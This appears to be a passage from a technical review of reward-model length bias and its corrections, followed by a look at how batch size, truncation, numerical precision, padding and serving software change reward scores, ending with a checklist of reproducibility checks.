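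Whether a reward model appears to favor longer or shorter answers also depends on how researchers measure it. On RewardBench 2, all five models give longer answers higher scores overall, with correlations between length and score from 0.27 to 0.61. The correlation is 0.37 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which penalized wordiness most on GSM8K. Longer answers in RewardBench 2 may be better, and the correlation also mixes answers to different prompts. Among 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation was −0.06.

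*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a moderate correlation of 0.31 between answer length and score across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The chosen answer was the longest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with about 20% if the choice were unrelated to length.

The correction in the table works on the vector that the scoring layer reads. The researchers average this vector over wordy correct solutions and over concise ones, and take the difference, scaled to length one, as a direction p. They then remove that direction from every hidden state h before scoring:

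h′ = h − (p · h) p.

This closed most of the gap in four models, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The scoring layer therefore used information about wordiness in the pooled vector, but the result doesn't show whether that information came from the data or from pooling.

### Length bias as a curve

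Many corrections assume that each extra token adds the same amount to the score. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learn the shape of the relation instead. They first train an ordinary reward model on 30,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. A small network then receives only an answer's length and learns to produce a value r̂ that correlates with the score r as closely as possible. Finally, training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, and the reward model's loss becomes

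L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + |ρ(r, r̂)|,

where ρ is the correlation across a batch. The second term penalizes the reward model for any score pattern that the small network can predict from length.

| Base model | Reward model | All pairs | Chosen answer longer | Rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
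| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | Corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The gap between the last two columns fell from 23.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen and from 33.2 to 2.7 for Gemma. Subtracting a fixed amount per token left gaps of about 21 points for Qwen and 28 for Gemma. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the chosen answer is longer in 58% of the pairs, which had raised the ordinary models' accuracy. In best-of-8 sampling, the correction raised the length-adjusted win rate by about four points for both models. It also shortened the selected answers from 148 tokens to 125 with Qwen and from 179 to 123 with Gemma.

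The fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases dips slightly. Right truncation would also flatten such a curve, but at a different answer length for each prompt, and 100 tokens is far below the usual limits. The curve therefore more likely reflects the preference data. The Gemma result also suggests that a model can be nearly free of length bias with its pooling unchanged.

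### What a later correction can repair

A developer can also correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the average score g of answers of each length and subtract it:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g(|y|).

Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, this cut the average size of the length correlation from 0.29 to 0.02. The best version, which first subtracts a fixed penalty per character, raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points.

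The method removes the length trend across all prompts, but best-of-N sampling depends on the trend among answers to the same prompt. When *One Bias After Another* tested the method on AlpacaEval, the correlation across prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value, but the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On GSM8K, the corrected scores of all four newer models favored longer solutions to the same problem more than the original scores did. This is probably because harder problems get longer solutions and lower scores. Scores therefore fall with length overall, and subtracting that trend raises the scores of long solutions relative to short ones. Removing the direction p from the hidden states worked better, leaving average within-prompt correlations of 0.04 on AlpacaEval and 0.01 on GSM8K.

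Neither kind of correction can restore text that a program cut before scoring. Suppose answers B and C have 400 and 600 tokens, and the reward model reads only their first 212 tokens, which are identical. Their original scores are equal, so after the correction

r′(x, B) − r′(x, C) = g(600) − g(400).

If the fitted trend rises by 0.001 points per token, the correction breaks the tie and B wins by 0.2 points only because it is shorter, whatever the missing endings contained. Measuring length after the cut would preserve the tie, but the scores still wouldn't show which answer was better. Correction could partly help with a fault that lowers the scores of all truncated texts by a similar amount, because a fitted curve can account for a steady drop.

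Correcting for length can also make a policy overconfident. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a penalty of up to 0.08 points per token. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the policy also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. Words that express doubt add tokens, so a policy penalized for each token may drop them first.

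### When longer answers are better

All these methods face the objection that people sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer answer. Huang, Qiu and colleagues assume that, on average, true quality does not depend on length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, because thorough explanations tend to be longer and some users ask for detail. If quality rises with length, removing the whole trend removes part of what the reward model should measure.

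Bu and colleagues respond by letting the prompt decide how much length should count. Their reward model has three outputs, combined as

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · ℓ(x, y).

Training pushes q to be uncorrelated with length and ℓ to correlate with it, while p, which depends only on the prompt, sets the weight of ℓ. On WebGPT, this version had an accuracy of 63.2% and a length correlation of −0.02. Accuracy was 62.2% for the ordinary model and 59.1% for the one trained on balanced data.

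Answers averaged 228 tokens for the policy trained with the adaptive model, 261 for the ordinary policy and 125 for the policy based on balanced data. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy's answers to the ordinary policy's in 37% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 28%; the rest were ties. When the policy based on balanced data was compared with the ordinary policy, GPT-4o preferred its answers in 25% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 45%. Removing all preference for length therefore seems to have made the answers worse here.

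A test can also avoid the objection by holding the content fixed. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite answers to be longer or shorter with the same meaning, and to produce answers of the same length with different content. A reward model's preference for the longer of two answers counts as coming from length if it usually reverses once their lengths match. Under this definition, a longer answer can still score higher because it contains more.

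### Missing experiments on truncation and pooling

No study appears to vary the length limit or the truncation side while measuring length bias. Researchers could score the pairs that Kim and colleagues construct under several length limits to see whether the effect of added words changes once the text exceeds the limit.

The closest evidence on pooling comes from Miao and colleagues, who compared last-token and mean pooling. Switching from last-token to mean pooling weakened the preference for long or formatted answers with two base models and strengthened it with a third.

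In preliminary experiments, Bu and colleagues found that length bias did not appear in every model and dataset. They suspect that it depends on the combination of data, training method and architecture.

The closest evidence on length limits is about accuracy. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by answer length and trained reward models on each. Ordinary reward models, which return a number, were about equally accurate on long answers whichever group they were trained on, while generative ones tended to do better after training on longer text. Dropping long pairs from the training data, as TRL does by default, may therefore reduce an ordinary reward model's accuracy only slightly. The experiment did not test whether it changes the model's preference for length.

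## Why the same reward model gives different results in different setups

A reward model with the same weights can give the same text different scores depending on the other texts in the batch, the number format, and the program that runs the model. The comparisons so far don't account for this. Most of the differences are tiny, but some setups have moved benchmark results by several points.

### The RewardBench investigation

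A RewardBench user found in 2024 that accuracy depended on the batch size, the number of texts a program scores at once. On the same test data from UltraFeedback, the model beaver-7b-v1.0-cost had an accuracy of 0.429 at batch size 1, 0.476 at 2 and 0.480 at 3. The maintainers investigated, and Interconnects published their findings by the end of July 2024.

This model scores how harmful an answer is, so its low accuracy on general preferences is expected. The gap between accuracies of 0.429 and 0.480 is harder to explain. It amounts to about 50 of the 985 pairs, and sampling error cannot account for it because the pairs were the same each time.

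The maintainers considered several causes but tested only some of them separately.

| Possible cause | What the maintainers did | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | Scored five copies of one text together | A DeBERTa model gave the copies different scores, for reasons that stayed unclear |
| Numerical precision | Tried a more precise format than 16-bit | Variation fell but did not disappear (no figures given) |
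| Chat template | Ran the harmfulness model with the correct and the wrong template | Average scores differed by about one point |
| Number of outputs | Noticed that many published reward models have more than one | Suspected only |
| Padding and truncation | Moved padding to the left and turned truncation off, both at once | Combined effect only |

They also suspected rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, because other Transformers users had reported similar numerical differences when using them.

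In the DeBERTa test, five identical copies of the input scored −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. A reward model built on GPT-NeoX scored all five copies −1.1133. Padding and truncation cannot explain the DeBERTa result, because all five rows contained the same tokens. The maintainers concluded that Transformers does not implement batching for DeBERTa and gives no warning.

*How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy, 2026) later compared batch sizes 1 and 8 with OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model. The scores were identical on a CPU and differed by at most 0.0016 on a GPU, which suggests that the architecture can handle batches correctly and the earlier fault was narrower. This study used 32-bit numbers, newer software and an engine built on ONNX Runtime, any of which could explain why its results differ from the earlier ones. Dropout accidentally left on would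 also give identical copies different scores, and the maintainers do not mention checking for it.

The next table gives the accuracy in percent before and after the maintainers turned off truncation and moved the padding. The margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over all pairs.

| Model and setup | Batch size 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
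| Harmfulness model, wrong template, before | 43.1 | – | – | 47.7 | – | −0.09 |
| Harmfulness model, wrong template, after | 46.6 | 47.8 | 47.9 | 46.7 | 46.5 | −0.09 |
| Harmfulness model, correct template, after | 45.2 | – | 46.0 | 45.6 | 46.1 | −0.16 |
| Older OpenAssistant model, after | 59.0 | – | – | 59.9 | 60.0 | 0.82 |
| Stronger reward model, after | 76.4 | – | – | 77.1 | 77.6 | 2.64 |

(The wording of the post leaves some doubt about whether the second row includes both changes, but its labels suggest that it does.)

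The gap between batch sizes 1 and 5 fell from 4.6 points to 0.1. Across all five batch sizes, accuracy still varied by 1.4 points. The maintainers estimate that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results. That estimate comes from a handful of models on one dataset and combines effects they did not separate.

### Small margins and exact ties

The same noise changes more verdicts when margins are small. Suppose one reward model has margins of 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and −0.8 on four pairs, and another has 0.10, 0.06, 0.03 and −0.04. If noise lowers every margin by 0.05, the second model's third margin becomes −0.02 and a correct verdict becomes wrong, while none of the first model's verdicts change.

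For small noise, the share of verdicts that change is approximately

f(0) · E|e|,

where f(0) is the density of the margins at zero and E|e| is the average size of the noise in a margin. If the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the noise averages 0.01, about 0.4% of verdicts change when the average margin is 0. The share is 0.24% when the average margin is 1, and 0.05% when it is 2.

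By this calculation, the harmfulness model would change about four verdicts out of 985, some in each direction. But before the maintainers' changes, going from batch size 1 to 5 raised the number of correct verdicts from 425 to 470. Ordinary noise would have to average more than 0.11 to change that many verdicts, yet the average chosen and rejected scores each moved by less than 0.001.

Exact ties could explain both facts. When right truncation removes both answers to a long prompt, the two inputs become identical. Their scores tie at batch size 1, and a program that requires the chosen answer to score higher counts the pair as wrong. In larger batches, the identical inputs can be batched with different texts, so rounding separates their scores slightly and about half of the pairs count as correct. About 90 such pairs would produce a gain of 45 correct pairs. Turning off truncation would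 remove these ties, which fits the smaller gap afterwards. The maintainers did not test this explanation, but counting equal scores at batch size 1 would test it.

They suggested that better reward models have larger margins and are therefore less sensitive to noise. The reasoning is sound, but their table does not show the effect. As the batch size increased from 1 to 20, the number of correct verdicts rose by 11 for the stronger model, 10 for the OpenAssistant model and 9 for the harmfulness model with the correct template. These are net changes, so verdicts that changed in opposite directions may have canceled out.

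A margin is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the noise. In the online discussion *Interpretation of scores*, a user noticed that a Skywork reward model's outputs were four to five times larger than those of other reward models. The developers attributed this to the data or the loss function. Multiplying all scores by five would not make the model more robust, because the rounding errors would also grow by a factor of about five.

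### Why the batch changes the numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

A GPU runs each operation with a small program called a kernel, which software libraries choose according to the shape of the data. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) explains, following work by Thinking Machines Lab, that a given kernel always returns the same result for the same input. But the choice of kernel can change with the batch, and a different kernel may add the numbers in a different order. The resulting differences are repeatable, so running the same batch twice may not expose them.

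*Detent* (2026) lists several places where this happens, including the attention code, which divides its work according to the batch, and the step that combines results from several GPUs. To prevent it, *Detent* holds constant the information that the software uses to choose kernels. However, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that some batch sizes share the same order of additions and give identical outputs.

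Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured the effects of such differences on a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 500 prompts and bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits. Moving a prompt from a batch of one to a batch of 50 changed the model's top-ranked next token on 1.0% of prompts. Switching between two mathematically equivalent ways of computing attention changed it on 8.0%. With 32-bit numbers, the two attention methods agreed to within 0.0001 in every output. The changes were concentrated on prompts where the top-ranked tokens had been nearly tied, as the argument about small margins predicts. These percentages are for next-token predictions and do not carry over directly to reward scores.

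Differences between setups can also come from bugs in the attention code, not just harmless rounding. Skywork warns that the default attention implementation for its 27-billion-parameter reward model may contain bugs that significantly reduce performance, and recommends two alternatives.

### Retraining, padding and wrong positions

The summarization reproduction by Huang and colleagues is a useful comparison because they trained each reward model with four random seeds. The table shows averages and standard deviations across seeds.

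| Measure | 1B model | 2.8B model | 6.9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Reddit summaries | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 68.9% ± 0.4 |
| Accuracy on news summaries | 62.7% ± 1.3 | 66.5% ± 1.0 | 68.6% ± 0.3 |
| Average score | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 4.78 ± 1.55 |

Retraining the whole model changed accuracy on Reddit summaries less than changing the batch size did in most of the RewardBench runs. The comparison is rough because the models and test sets differ, but it suggests that an error of 1 to 3% is not inevitable in every setup. Accuracy is much less stable on small subsets. For the 1B model, accuracy in one group of news pairs had a standard deviation of 13.9 points across seeds.

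Average scores varied far more than accuracy, because the training loss constrains only the differences between scores. For example, a developer who keeps every answer scoring above 3 could select very different numbers of answers with two equally accurate reward models.

Switching the padding side hardly changed the average score in this study, because the program evidently still read the score at the right token. Reading it at the wrong token has a much larger effect, as the next table shows.

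| Change | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Left instead of right padding, 6.9B summarization model (Huang and colleagues) | 0.0005 on average |
| Batch size 8 instead of 1, DeBERTa on a GPU, 32-bit (Pulipaka and colleagues) | At most 0.0016 |
| ONNX Runtime instead of PyTorch, same model on a GPU (Pulipaka and colleagues) | At most 0.0042 |
| Score read one token early, one summary, 1B model (Huang and colleagues) | 0.41 |
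| Five identical texts, DeBERTa, 16-bit (Interconnects) | Up to 0.77 |
| Score read at an early word of the same summary (Huang and colleagues) | 7.69 |

These models use different scales, but the gap between the first three rows and the rest is large enough to be informative. The DeBERTa spread of 0.77 is hundreds of times larger than the spacing between neighboring 16-bit numbers of that size, so a fault is a more likely cause than rounding of the final score.

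Repeating the calculation with 32-bit numbers should sharply shrink a score difference caused by rounding, but leave one caused by reading the wrong token about the same. A difference caused by reading the wrong token also tends to grow or jump as the amount of padding changes. The size of the difference alone is a weaker test, because a wrong token can happen to have a similar score.

### Different programs, different outputs

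Developers often train a reward model with Transformers and then run it with a serving program such as vLLM or SGLang, which can process many texts quickly. The scores can be very close in both setups. The model card for Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 family of reward models, lists expected scores for a correct and an incorrect solution to a word problem. They are 23.0 and 3.59375 in Transformers, and 23.125 and 3.578125 in SGLang.

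Both differences are exactly one rounding step in bfloat16, where neighboring numbers are 0.125 apart between 16 and 32 and 0.015625 apart between 2 and 4. They don't matter here because the scores are more than 19 points apart. In best-of-N sampling, however, several good answers might score near 23, where bfloat16 scores must either tie or differ by at least 0.125, so switching programs could change which answer ranks first.

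The two examples also treat long texts differently. The SGLang server has a limit of 16,384 tokens, the maximum length in training, while the Transformers code sets no limit.

Larger discrepancies can come from the function that a serving program applies to the score. Many classifiers turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each output by the sum over all outputs. A reward model has only one output z, so softmax gives

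e^z / e^z = 1

for every answer. Sigmoid, the usual function for a single output, keeps the order of the scores but compresses high ones. Scores of 4 and 8 become 0.982 and 0.9997, so a policy in training would gain almost nothing from the second four points. With 32-bit numbers, every score above about 17 becomes exactly 1.

According to an older version of vLLM's *Pooling Models*, the "reward" task by default returned results for all positions without softmax, while the "classify" task returned the result for the last position with softmax. A user who took the first number from the "reward" task as the score would have been reading the value at the start of the prompt, which is the same for every answer.

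According to vLLM's *Reward Usages*, current versions instead use "classify" for reward models that give one score per text and "token_classify" for those that score tokens or steps. According to vLLM's *Classification Usages*, the program applies an activation function, such as sigmoid, by default "in most cases", but users can turn it off. The same page shows that vLLM adds special tokens to plain text by default but not to chat messages, so a user who applies the chat template first and sends the result as plain text may get two start tokens.

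SGLang has two classification endpoints. According to its documentation, "/classify" was originally meant for reward models, and Skywork's example uses it. The other, "/v1/classify", imitates vLLM and applies softmax unless the model's settings declare a task with several independent labels. Taken literally, this rule would give every answer from a single-output reward model a score of 1, though this is inferred from the documentation and is not a reported fault.

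Some errors are easy to notice. In December 2024, xs1997zju (2024) ran an NVIDIA reward model in vLLM with the "embed" task and got a list of 8,192 numbers instead of the expected score of −3.28125. Others are harder to trace. *Reward model returns 0 scores for all cases* (iseesaw) reports that a Skywork model scored every text zero on four GPUs. The developers tried two, four and eight GPUs of another type and could not reproduce the problem. They suggested updating the software but did not identify the cause.

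### Checks before comparing scores

Each of the following checks would detect a fault that developers have documented or a closely related one:

1. Record how often the program cuts chosen answers and how often it cuts rejected ones. Count the pairs that become identical and the pairs with equal scores. In RewardBench, truncation removed end tokens, and ties may have caused much of the batch-size effect. Check the total number of pairs as well, because Hugging Face's Accelerate library can add or remove examples when it prepares data for several GPUs, as Interconnects notes.

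2. Print the token at which the program reads the score, for a short and a long text in the same batch. It should be the same kind of token as in training. This would have exposed the BioGPT fault under left padding and the missing end tokens in the Mistral-based model.

3. Score a text without padding, then with padding on each side. With 32-bit numbers, differences should be no more than a few thousandths of a point for models with scores of ordinary size. A larger difference suggests a wrong position or a faulty attention mask.

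4. Rescore the data at batch size 1 and count every verdict that changes, in either direction. This need not take long. On a laptop GPU, Pulipaka and colleagues scored about 40 texts per second one at a time, 54 in batches of eight texts of similar length, and only 10 in batches of eight padded to a fixed length. Scoring several copies of one text in the same batch would also reveal the DeBERTa problem.

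5. Reproduce an example with published scores, such as Skywork's two solutions. A list of thousands of numbers points to the wrong pooling task. Scores that are all 1, or that all lie between 0 and 1 when the published ones do not, point to an unwanted activation function.

6. Save the settings along with the results. For exact replay, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends recording the versions of the model, tokenizer and serving program, the attention code, the numerical precision, the state of the cache and the way the program forms batches. For a reward model, the record also needs the chat template, length limit, truncation side, padding side, padding token and activation function.
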